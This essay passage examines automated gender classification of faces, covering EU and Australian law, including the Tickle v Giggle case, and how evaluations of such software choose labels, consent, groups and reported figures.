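The ban does not apply to labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*. This helps auditors, who must sort test pictures by traits such as race to calculate error rates for each subgroup.

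EU lawmakers could have banned gender classifiers only in certain places. Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act does this for software that infers emotions, banning it at work and in schools unless the purpose is medical or concerns safety. No similar rule forbids gender classifiers at toilet doors.

The Article 5 bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission issued its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). A Commission official said the guidelines are not legally binding, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers*. The guidelines could not add gender to the list in any case, because that would require amending the Act.

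### Notice and testing

Article 50 of the Act requires anyone who uses a biometric categorisation system to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use. The Act's preamble names sex among the categories such systems assign, so the duty covers gender classifiers. The Norwegian pizzeria's screen would need a sign if it stood in an EU country. Article 50 does not require consent, so it does little for people who object to being labelled without their consent. Some police uses are exempt, as are minor features of another service, such as a photo filter.

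The Act also has a "high-risk" category for systems that are legal but subject to duties. It includes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes", and it is unclear whether gender is one. EU law forbids sex discrimination, so sex is a protected attribute in the ordinary sense. But another explanatory paragraph ties the phrase to a list of sensitive data in the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and that list also omits gender. On this narrower reading, a gender classifier is high-risk only if a customer uses it for something that is high-risk for another reason, such as choosing job applicants.

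Vendors of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and tell customers how accurate their systems are, including for particular groups of people where appropriate. This is close to what auditors want, except that vendors usually do the testing themselves.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for this kind of system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have started. The duty to inform people is separate from the high-risk rules and kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. In December 2026, the Act therefore requires a shop with a gender-counting camera to put up a notice but does not require anyone to test the camera.

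### The campaign of 2021

Gender was left off the list deliberately. In April 2021, All Out, an international LGBT+ campaign group, joined Access Now and others in asking the EU to ban automated recognition of gender and sexual orientation. More than 60 organisations signed a letter to the Commission, citing misgendering, exposure and the lack of consent among their reasons.

The Commission published its draft of the AI Act a week or so later, on 21 April. The draft contained no such ban and required only that people be told about biometric categorisation. In June 2021 the EU's data-protection authorities recommended banning the use of biometrics to group people by ethnicity, gender, or political or sexual orientation. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban on categorisation by sensitive characteristics, and its press release gave gender as the first example.

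Parliament then had to agree a final text with the national governments. The campaign had wanted both gender and sexual orientation on the list, but that text kept sexual orientation and left gender out.

### Gender labels as personal data

The GDPR gives some kinds of data stricter protection. Gender is not one of them, and biometric data counts only when someone uses it to identify a person. The stricter rules therefore do not cover a camera that counts women without identifying anyone. The ordinary rules still apply to a gender label attached to an identifiable person, and the EU's Court of Justice decided cases on two of them in 2025.

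The French railway company in *Mousse* made online customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". The court held that the company did not need this information to sell a ticket, since it could use a greeting that fits everyone. An online shop that guesses a customer's gender from a picture to choose a greeting would face the same objection.

*Deldits* concerned an Iranian trans man whom Hungary's asylum authority had recorded as female. The court held that a public authority must correct inaccurate gender data and cannot demand proof of surgery first. This supports people who want to correct a classifier's label. But the court also tied accuracy to the purpose for which the data was collected, so a vendor could argue that a "perceived gender" field accurately records how the software classified a face.

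The best-known statute in the United States is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry and lets individuals sue. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court read it as covering only data that can identify a person. On that reading, companies don't need consent to use a classifier whose measurements cannot identify anyone, even if it labels people by gender.

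### How Giggle decided who was a woman

Australian courts have dealt with gender labelling through discrimination law, in the case between Roxanne Tickle and the women's app Giggle for Girls. The 2024 trial judgment and the Federal Court of Australia's appeal judgment, *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026), describe in detail what the software did and what a person decided.

Sall Grover founded Giggle as an online space for women only, and by September 2021 it had about 20,000 users. To join, a user gave a phone number and took a selfie, which software from Kairos labelled as female or male. The app let in users labelled female and showed those labelled male a message to try again, without notifying anyone at Giggle.

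Grover told the court that she chose an accuracy level of 94% so that a poor photo would be less likely to shut out a woman, while most men would still fail. The trial judge said only that the software "purportedly" achieved 94%. Customers can usually set a threshold but not an accuracy, so the figure may have been a threshold. Between 50 and 5,000 people tried to join each day. If the software was right about 94% of men, it would have admitted 300 on a day when 5,000 men tried to join.

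Giggle therefore added a second check, in which Grover, her mother and a friend looked through the selfies the software had accepted and blocked anyone they took for a man. The Federal Court of Australia found at trial that Grover had probably done nearly all of this herself.

The second check caught mistakes in only one direction. A woman whom the software took for a man got no review unless she wrote in. Grover testified that her team routinely deleted emails or left them unread, because so many were abuse from men. Kairos's software had often mislabelled darker-skinned women in the 2018 re-test of Gender Shades. Giggle used a later version with its own settings, so its error rate may have been different, but the company would not have seen such errors under its procedure.

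### What happened to Tickle

Tickle is a trans woman whose Queensland birth certificate, updated after surgery, records her as female. She joined Giggle in February 2021. The software accepted her selfie, and for some months she read other users' posts. In September or early October she found that she could no longer post or comment.

Tickle emailed Grover, who apologised, asked for her phone number and promised to "personally look into it right now". After Tickle sent the number and later called, Grover looked up the selfie, saw what she described as a male person, and blocked the number. Tickle had written eight emails in all. In December 2021 she complained to the Australian Human Rights Commission, and after Giggle declined conciliation she went to court.

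Grover did not remember the original removal, but she testified that on seeing such a photo she would have "just gone, Male, and blocked". The trial judge thought she had probably worked through a backlog and first seen the February selfie in September.

The software and a human reviewer reached different conclusions from the same photograph. Both judged Tickle's perceived gender, but Giggle wanted to know her sex at birth. Even her birth certificate would have supported the software's answer.

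### The judgments

Since 2013, Australia's Sex Discrimination Act has covered gender identity, which it defines to include gender-related appearance. The Act distinguishes direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of a protected trait, from indirect discrimination, which is imposing a condition that puts people with the trait at a disadvantage.

In August 2024 the trial judge rejected the claim of direct discrimination because Tickle had not shown that Grover knew she was trans, but he accepted the claim of indirect discrimination. According to LSJ's *Tickle v Giggle*, he found that the condition imposed was having to look like a cis woman in the submitted photo, and held that not knowing Tickle's gender identity was no defence. He awarded her A$10,000.

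Both sides appealed, and on 15 May 2026 three judges went further in Tickle's favour. They found that Giggle had discriminated directly, first by removing her and then by refusing to let her back, and they doubled the award to A$20,000. Justice Perry, who wrote the main reasons, gave several arguments against requiring the discriminator to know that someone is trans:

- People usually judge a stranger's gender by impression, and the law would miss most discrimination if it ignored those judgements.
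- A trans person should not have to reveal that she is trans to get protection.
- A company that does not accept that trans women are women could always say that it saw only a man, and so escape the law.

Giggle argued that the court should compare Tickle with a cis man, whom the app would also have refused. The judges compared her with a cis woman, because treating a trans woman as a man was one of the things Parliament meant to stop. They also rejected Giggle's main defence, that the app was a special measure to promote equality between men and women. They held that such a measure does not excuse discrimination based on gender identity.

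Grover asked the High Court, Australia's highest, to hear a further appeal. On 10 September 2026, six judges refused (*Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*, 2026), seeing "no reason to doubt" the lower court's reading of the special-measures rule (Law and Religion Australia, *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful*, 2026). Tickle hopes the refusal brings clarity to the legal protection of trans people (Watson, *Roxanne Tickle responds to High Court ruling*, 2026).

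Law and Religion Australia, whose author thinks the decision was wrong, notes that such a refusal sets no binding precedent. The May judgment still binds single judges of the Federal Court, but the High Court has not decided what "sex" means in the Act and could do so in another case.

### What the case means for software

The software admitted Tickle, so no court has ruled on a gender classifier that turned a trans woman away. The appeal did, however, remove an obstacle to liability in such a case. Under the trial judge's approach, direct discrimination depended on knowledge that the person was trans. Software has no such knowledge, so a company that left the decision to it could hardly have been liable for direct discrimination.

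Direct discrimination might still be hard to prove against a service that welcomes trans women but uses software that sometimes rejects them, because the appeal judges relied partly on Giggle's policy of excluding trans women. A claim of indirect discrimination would fit better, since it concerns the effect of a condition, but the company could defend itself by proving that the condition was reasonable. Giggle barely raised that defence at trial, and the appeal judges refused to let it pursue the defence later. Whether a face check is a reasonable way to run a women's service therefore remains undecided.

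### Face scans as a check of sex

Some people want women's services to admit users by sex at birth. Grover, the founder of a female-only app, took her case to the High Court to defend services "based on biological sex, not gender identity", according to IBTimes UK's *Female-Only App Founder Launches New Court Fight After Trans Inclusion Ruling*. In Britain, the Supreme Court held in April 2025 that "sex" in the Equality Act means biological sex, which gives women-only services there a legal reason to consider it when admitting users. An app has no staff at a door to check who enters, and taking a selfie is quicker than submitting a document. Grover told the court that the software was there to "aid us in gatekeeping".

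How well a face scan would do this depends on the rule it has to enforce. At the entrance to a women's service, the average results for #transwoman and #transman pictures in the 2019 Instagram test would give these errors:

| Rule for entry | Trans women | Trans men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Female at birth | 87.3% wrongly admitted | 70.5% wrongly refused |
| Identifies as a woman | 12.7% wrongly refused | 29.5% wrongly admitted |

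The software fits the second rule much better, so anyone who wants the first has a strong reason not to rely on it. The figures come from services tested in 2019, which did not include Kairos. But to reverse the pattern, newer software would have to ignore the effects of hormones, surgery and grooming.

A selfie check also creates a store of faces that someone can steal. In July 2025 Tea, an American app where women share warnings about men they date, disclosed that hackers had taken about 72,000 images, including about 13,000 selfies and identity documents that users had submitted for verification.

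Australian law limits the alternatives too. The Sex Discrimination Act forbids asking for information in order to discriminate, for example by asking a woman with a deep voice for her medical history when other applicants don't have to give theirs. In September 2026 a tribunal in New South Wales ordered a health service to pay A$35,000 to a trans employee. During a job transfer, the service had asked for the employee's previous names through someone who would sit on the interview panel. Law and Religion Australia argues that this decision was wrong as well.

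Giggle has been offline since August 2022. Grover told the trial court that she was having it rebuilt but would not reopen it unless she could lawfully exclude everyone she regards as male. Excluding them lawfully would now require a change in the Act, one of its general exemptions, or a specific exemption from the Human Rights Commission. In 2023 the Commission refused a specific exemption to the Lesbian Action Group, which wanted to hold events that excluded trans women, among others. A tribunal upheld the refusal, but in April 2026 a Federal Court judge allowed the group's challenge.

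## How evaluations are designed in light of the dispute

A law can require vendors to report accuracy for particular groups, but an evaluator still has to decide who belongs to which group and which labels count as correct. Critics who reject gender classifiers, auditors who test them and researchers who use them to count people by gender make these decisions differently, so the same software can score 99% or 0%.

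### Whether to score the task at all

Keyes and Hoefsloot would object even to a gender classifier with a perfect score, so a benchmark that ranks classifiers is of little use to them. Keyes does want a test of how often the software misgenders trans people. Auditors such as Buolamwini score products that companies already sell. Researchers who count faces in films need error rates to correct their totals.

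Raji and colleagues want auditors to choose their tasks deliberately. They warn that for gender classification, closing the accuracy gap "may not be the most ethical focus of impact".

Many evaluations are not designed to test whether gender classifiers should be used at all. Krishnan and colleagues list surveillance and law enforcement among the uses of these classifiers, call fairness a matter of social justice, and then compare networks to see which performs most evenly across men and women of seven races. That comparison could show that one network is better than another, but not that people should stop using all of them.

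Scoring a gender classifier makes sense if it is already labelling people and a bad result might lead someone to withdraw or restrict it. It also makes sense if a researcher needs its error rates to correct a count made with it. A benchmark for classifiers that nobody has deployed mostly helps their developers.

### What counts as the right answer

Evaluators call the labels they treat as correct the ground truth. These labels can come from people's own answers, observers, names and titles (as in Gender Shades), or official records. Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (*Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, 2021) asked people directly because appearance can differ from how people identify. The gender labels in MORPH, an older collection of faces that they mention, come from government-issued identity documents. UTKFace, a widely used collection of web photographs, has labels for "apparent" gender,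 meaning that the people pictured did not supply them (*Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, 2022).

A trans man may have a beard and be known to all his colleagues as a man while his identity card still lists him as female. If a classifier labels him "male", the label is correct when checked against his own answer, observers' judgments or his name, but wrong when checked against his card.

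The right source for a gender label depends on what the label is for. If it affects how people treat someone, that person's own answer should decide it. Observers' judgements are better for counting women in films. Records suit only questions about records, such as how often a border terminal would report a mismatch with a passport. Names and titles are a reasonable compromise for politicians whom nobody can easily ask, but they fail for many trans and non-binary people.

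Evaluators should also name what they measured. Krishnan and colleagues cite ISO/IEC 22116, an international document on demographic differences in biometrics. It defines gender as being male or female in social, cultural or behavioural respects, and sex as being male or female in biological respects. They write that "sex" would suit their study better but keep "gender" to match earlier papers. Their labels came from people who looked at photographs, so neither word fits, and "perceived gender" would have been accurate. Both definitions also assume that everyone is male or female, so an evaluator who follows them has no category for non-binary people.

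### Which categories to offer

Casual Conversations, a set of videos published by Facebook (now Meta), has four gender labels: male, female, other, and "N/A", which includes people who preferred not to say. Hazirbas and colleagues, who collected the labels, call this scheme "over simplistic". Only about three of the 3,011 participants (0.1%) chose "other".

MIAP, a set of labels that annotators added to a large collection of web photographs, uses the categories "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" and "unknown". This wording makes clear that the label describes how someone looks.

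FHIBE, the Sony AI benchmark, collected participants' pronouns. According to the supplement by Xiang and colleagues, participants could choose one or more of she, he, they and ze, or answer "none of the above" or "prefer not to say". The researchers concede that pronouns do not correspond to any particular visual feature, but argue that gender and sex don't either, since hormones and surgery change faces and some people's features are ambiguous.

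Offering more gender categories achieves little if the evaluation leaves them out of the results. The FHIBE results tables have columns only for "She" and "He". The full dataset contains 10,941 appearances of a person in a picture, but the two columns add up to 10,862, so at least 79 appearances belong to people who chose neither pronoun, and more if anyone chose both. When Xiang and colleagues ran the same software on older datasets, they also left out people whose gender the annotators had marked "unsure" or "unknown".

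Percentages for small groups are unreliable, but an evaluator can still report the counts, such as "the software found 70 of 79 faces", so that readers at least know the test included these people.

### How to get consent

A critic who objects to labelling people without asking them cannot consistently accept a test built from scraped photographs. Auditors have sometimes used photographs without the subjects' consent, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with official portraits of politicians. Casual Conversations and FHIBE use images of people who consented.

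Paid participants in Atlanta, Houston, Miami, New Orleans and Richmond agreed to the use of their likenesses in the Casual Conversations dataset. Each made about 15 one-minute videos of themselves chatting about various topics, for a total of 45,186 videos. They gave their own age and gender, and eight raters judged their skin type. A second version has 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries. Xiang and colleagues criticize it for giving no details of how its makers obtained consent.

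Sony AI documents consent for FHIBE in much more detail. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that participants learned in advance that strangers might use their pictures for deepfakes or fake dating profiles. If someone withdraws, Sony promises to act within 30 days, issue a new version without their pictures, and tell users to delete the old one. It cannot undo publications or software that others have already made with the data.

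Even with this effort, consent was hard to verify. Of 28,703 pictures it collected, Sony AI rejected 5,855, about a fifth, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because it suspected that the people who sent them were not the people in them. Xiang and colleagues suspect that fair pay attracted some of this fraud, since vendors paid more for people who were hard to recruit. When the team checked 400 of the remaining 2,017 people by hand, it found pictures of 14 of them (3.5%) online and removed those people too. The published set therefore probably still includes a few people who never agreed to be in it.

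Asking for consent also affects who takes part. Sony AI excluded residents of four US states, including Illinois, whose biometric privacy law lets individuals sue. Hutiri and Hoag warn that in some places a person's pronouns can expose them to discrimination. A non-binary person living under a hostile government has good reason not to publish their face with their pronouns. The people whom a wrong label would hurt most may therefore be the least likely to appear in a consent-based test.

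### Which figure to report

Suppose an evaluator tests an ordinary two-label classifier on 1,000 people who have stated their gender. Of these, 960 are cis, 20 are trans men and women, and 20 are non-binary. The evaluator could report any of these figures:

| Who is counted | Labelled correctly | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 962 of 1,000 | 96.2% |
| Everyone except non-binary people | 962 of 980 | 98.2% |
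| Cis people | 950 of 960 | 99.0% |
| Trans men and women | 12 of 20 | 60.0% |
| Non-binary people | 0 of 20 | 0% |

All five figures are correct. A vendor would probably advertise 98.2% or 99.0%. An auditor would report the worst group, or the gap between groups. A critic of the task might prefer to count the people the software misgendered. There were 38, and 28 of them were trans or non-binary, although these groups make up only 4% of the test.

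Overall accuracy gives developers a poor incentive. Correcting nine of the ten mistakes about cis people raises it to 97.1%, while correcting all eight mistakes about trans people raises it only to 97.0%.

The accuracy gap between groups can also mislead. A developer could close the gap between cis and trans people by making the software wrong about 384 cis people instead of 10, which would help nobody. Evaluators should therefore publish the accuracy for each group as well as the gap.

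The worst group's figure has a different weakness, which is that it comes from a small sample. With 20 trans people in the test, a measured accuracy of 60% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 39% to 78%. Narrowing the margin to five points either way would take about 370 trans people, and recruiting that many at random from a population like this one would mean testing about 18,500 people. The zero for non-binary people has no sampling uncertainty, because a system with only two labels can never classify them correctly.

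In *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021), Liu, Zhang and colleagues used the Casual Conversations dataset to test speech recognition software. Their most accurate program got 7.5% of words wrong for women, 9.9% for men and 21.6% for people in the "other" category. They report a gender gap of 33%, calculated from women and men only. If they had compared the best and worst groups, as they did for skin type, the gap would have been 188%. Leaving out the "other" category is understandable, because its figure rests on about 12 minutes of speech, while the other two rest on hundreds of hours. But the table should then label the 33% as a gap between men and women.

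### Counting people who get no label

Suppose the developer of the software in the example adds a confidence threshold, with these results:

| Group | Correct label | Wrong label | No label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cis people (960) | 918 | 2 | 40 |
| Trans men and women (20) | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Non-binary people (20) | 0 | 6 | 14 |

The number of people misgendered fell from 38 to 12, and accuracy among the people who got a label was 98.7%. But the software gave no label to 4% of cis people, 30% of trans people and 70% of non-binary people.

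Whether this is good depends on what happens to people without a label. If an advertising screen shows them a neutral advert, they lose nothing. If a door opens only when the software returns "female", the threshold means that some people who would have been mislabelled are refused entry instead. An evaluator should therefore find out what the system does with the people in the third column.

Users need different figures from an evaluation depending on their purpose. For example, accuracy for trans people, measured against their self-reported gender, would not help a researcher correcting a count of women in films.

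### Testing detection and matching by gender

An evaluator can study how face software performs for people of different genders without having it classify anyone's gender. People state their gender or pronouns, the software performs some other task, and the evaluator compares the results across groups.

In the FHIBE evaluation of face detection, two detectors found the faces of people who use "she" slightly better than those of people who use "he". For one detector, a major cause was the lack of visible hair. Men without visible hair were often bald, which made their faces hard to locate, whereas women without visible hair usually wore close-fitting headwear that left the outline of the face clear.

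For face matching the difference went the other way. Xiang and colleagues set each matcher to accept only 0.1% of pairs that showed two different people, then measured how many pairs showing the same person it accepted. They did the same with IMDB-WIKI, the collection of celebrity photographs:

| Matcher | FHIBE, "she" | FHIBE, "he" | IMDB-WIKI, female | IMDB-WIKI, male |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
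| FaceNet | 60% | 82% | 47% | 51% |
| ArcFace | 87% | 98% | 66% | 66% |
| CurricularFace | 97% | 99% | 71% | 70% |

Testing ArcFace only on celebrities would have shown no gap, but testing it on FHIBE shows one of 11 points. Xiang and colleagues attribute the gap to hair, because people who use "she" vary their hairstyles more from picture to picture. Sony AI writes in *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) that bias starts with the data, but its researchers advise developers to make matchers cope with changes of hairstyle, not just to collect more pictures of particular groups. This would spare people from having their faces collected to fix someone else's product.

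These figures use the same false match rate for every group. A deployed system normally uses one threshold for everyone, which may produce more false matches for one group than another. An evaluator who wants to predict what users will experience should report false matches and false non-matches for each group at the system's threshold.

The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, published in 2024, sets requirements for estimating and reporting how the performance of biometric recognition varies between demographic groups. In this standard, recognition means establishing who someone is, so it covers Uber's identity check but not a gender label. A vendor could follow it for face matching and publish nothing about the gender classifier sold in the same package.

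Casual Conversations supports similar tests. Hazirbas and colleagues used it to examine the five winning programs from a contest to detect faked videos, and found that all five did poorly at identifying fakes showing people with the darkest skin.

Neither benchmark can measure the failure that locked Janey Webb out of Uber, because that would require photos of people known to be trans from before and after their transition. An evaluator would have to recruit trans people willing to provide both, and protect the paired photos especially carefully.

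### Testing whether a model declines to guess

General-purpose models that read images can describe a person without giving a gender, so an evaluator can test whether they leave it out. In the simplest test, the evaluator shows a model a picture and asks for the person's gender. This does not detect models that mention gender without being asked.

Xiang and colleagues found that BLIP-2, a model from 2023, sometimes assigned a gender to the person in a picture, although none of their questions mentioned gender. When they asked why the person was likeable, some answers took the form "because she is a woman". An evaluator should therefore include ordinary requests, such as asking what the person is doing, and count the gendered words in the answers.

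The wording of a question also affects how often a model answers. BLIP-2 replied 36.3% of the time when asked what the person was convicted of, and 19.2% of the time when asked what crimes the person had committed. No picture could justify an answer to either question. For each type of question, Xiang and colleagues used the wording that drew the most replies. This is a good way to find bias, but it overstates how often the model would answer other wordings. A refusal rate based on one wording is weak evidence, and an empty reply may mean only that the model failed to produce text.

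Evaluators should also break refusals down by group. When CLIP chose among written descriptions of people in FHIBE, its probability of choosing one that mentioned no gender, such as "a photo of a person", was 0.69 for people who use "he" and 0.38 for people who use "she". Xiang and colleagues interpret this gap as CLIP treating men as the default. CLIP can only pick from the list, so these choices are not refusals, but the same pattern would matter in a model that can refuse. A model that usually outputs "person" for men and "woman" for women has a low overall rate of guessing gender but still treats men as the default.

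It is less clear which answer should count as a pass. Someone who rejects all guessing of gender would score every refusal as correct, but a blind user who wants to know what is in a wedding photograph may reasonably disagree. An evaluator can avoid part of this conflict by testing each picture twice, once alone and once with a caption that gives the person's pronouns. When the caption is included, a model that avoids those pronouns protects nobody, because the user already has the information.

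### Testing the deployment

Raji and colleagues compare audits of face software with tax audits. Studies in Australia and Malaysia found that companies paid more of their taxes when auditors examined both the companies' accounts and how the companies prepared them. Raji and colleagues want auditors of face software to examine how a company collected its data, which tests it ran, and what safeguards it built.

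They illustrate this with software that names celebrities. Clarifai's service correctly named the celebrity in about 95% of the pictures in their test. The accuracy figure did not show that its list of 10,000 celebrities was 74% white, compared with about 37% of a list Microsoft had released.

An evaluation of a gender classifier can examine how it is used as well as how accurate it is. An accuracy test could have estimated how many women Giggle's software would turn away, but it would not have shown that the company rarely reviewed those refusals. Likewise, an accuracy test of BVG's camera in Berlin would not have shown that the ticket discount could work without it.

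An evaluator can begin by asking what the label decides, whether people could be asked their gender instead, and how someone can challenge a mistake. If the answers are bad enough, the accuracy test is not worth running. People who reject the task and people who accept some uses of it can both work this way, though they will disagree about which answers are bad enough.

### Saying what the result may be used for

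Auditors such as Buolamwini have stated the limits of their results in papers and testimony. Benchmark makers can go further and put limits in the licence.

The licence for Casual Conversations prohibits training models with its labels. According to Liu and colleagues, users may not develop models that predict the labels, but they may measure how well an algorithm works for people with each label. An auditor can therefore use it to test gender classifiers, as Hazirbas and colleagues did.

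FHIBE's rules are stricter. Hutiri and Hoag write that users may not infer the gender of people in the pictures or use the dataset to evaluate biometric categorisation tools. As written, these rules would stop an outside auditor from testing Amazon's gender labels on FHIBE. Yet FHIBE's makers had CLIP choose among gendered descriptions of the same people and published how often it was wrong. They did this to expose bias and otherwise condemn the task, but an outside auditor would have the same purpose.

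The restriction makes sense for new products because it stops developers from using a consent-based benchmark to improve and advertise a gender classifier, but it makes less sense for products already on sale. Keyes wanted figures on how often such software misgenders people, and the rule prevents anyone from measuring this with one of the few face datasets whose subjects agreed to a test. An exception for independent auditors who publish their results would remove most of this problem.

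### A gender classifier that its makers disown

Meister and colleagues face the conflict most directly, because they trained gender classifiers while opposing their use. They wanted to know whether researchers can remove gender from a set of pictures, as some methods for reducing bias try to do. For example, some cover up the people in the pictures so that captioning software cannot learn stereotypes from them.

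Their classifiers showed that hiding gender in images mostly fails. On COCO pictures shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, in which nobody can make out a person, the classifier still scored 59.2% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. Given only the positions of 17 points on the body, such as the elbows and knees, it scored 64.8%. They also found that 76.8% of the information removed by a popular method for hiding gender came from the scene, not the person. They therefore advise developers to measure and correct unequal performance openly instead of trying to hide gender.

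They reject using automatic gender recognition in practice and write that they never use the classifier's labels as an end in themselves. They chose the name "gender artifact model" to emphasize this.

The disclaimer largely answers the scientific objection, because the paper uses "gender" to mean perceived gender expression sorted into two groups and does not claim to detect anyone's identity. It also answers most of the objection about harm, since nobody acts on a label for any particular person. It does not answer the objection about consent, because the people in the photographs never agreed to be labelled or studied, although annotators had described or labelled them before the study began. It also does not answer the objection that the study treats gender as binary, which the team concedes.

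A more exact name would have helped with the last objection. The COCO labels came from captions that people had written about the pictures, so the classifier predicted whether a caption described a man or a woman. Saying so would have told readers what the software learned, without suggesting that each picture contains one of two genders.

The study's results are a better defence of it than its disclaimer, because they show that a "gender" prediction can depend on the colour of the background, which gives readers a reason to distrust such predictions. The same disclaimer on a paper whose main result was a more accurate gender classifier would have had little effect, because anyone could have ignored it and used the classifier.
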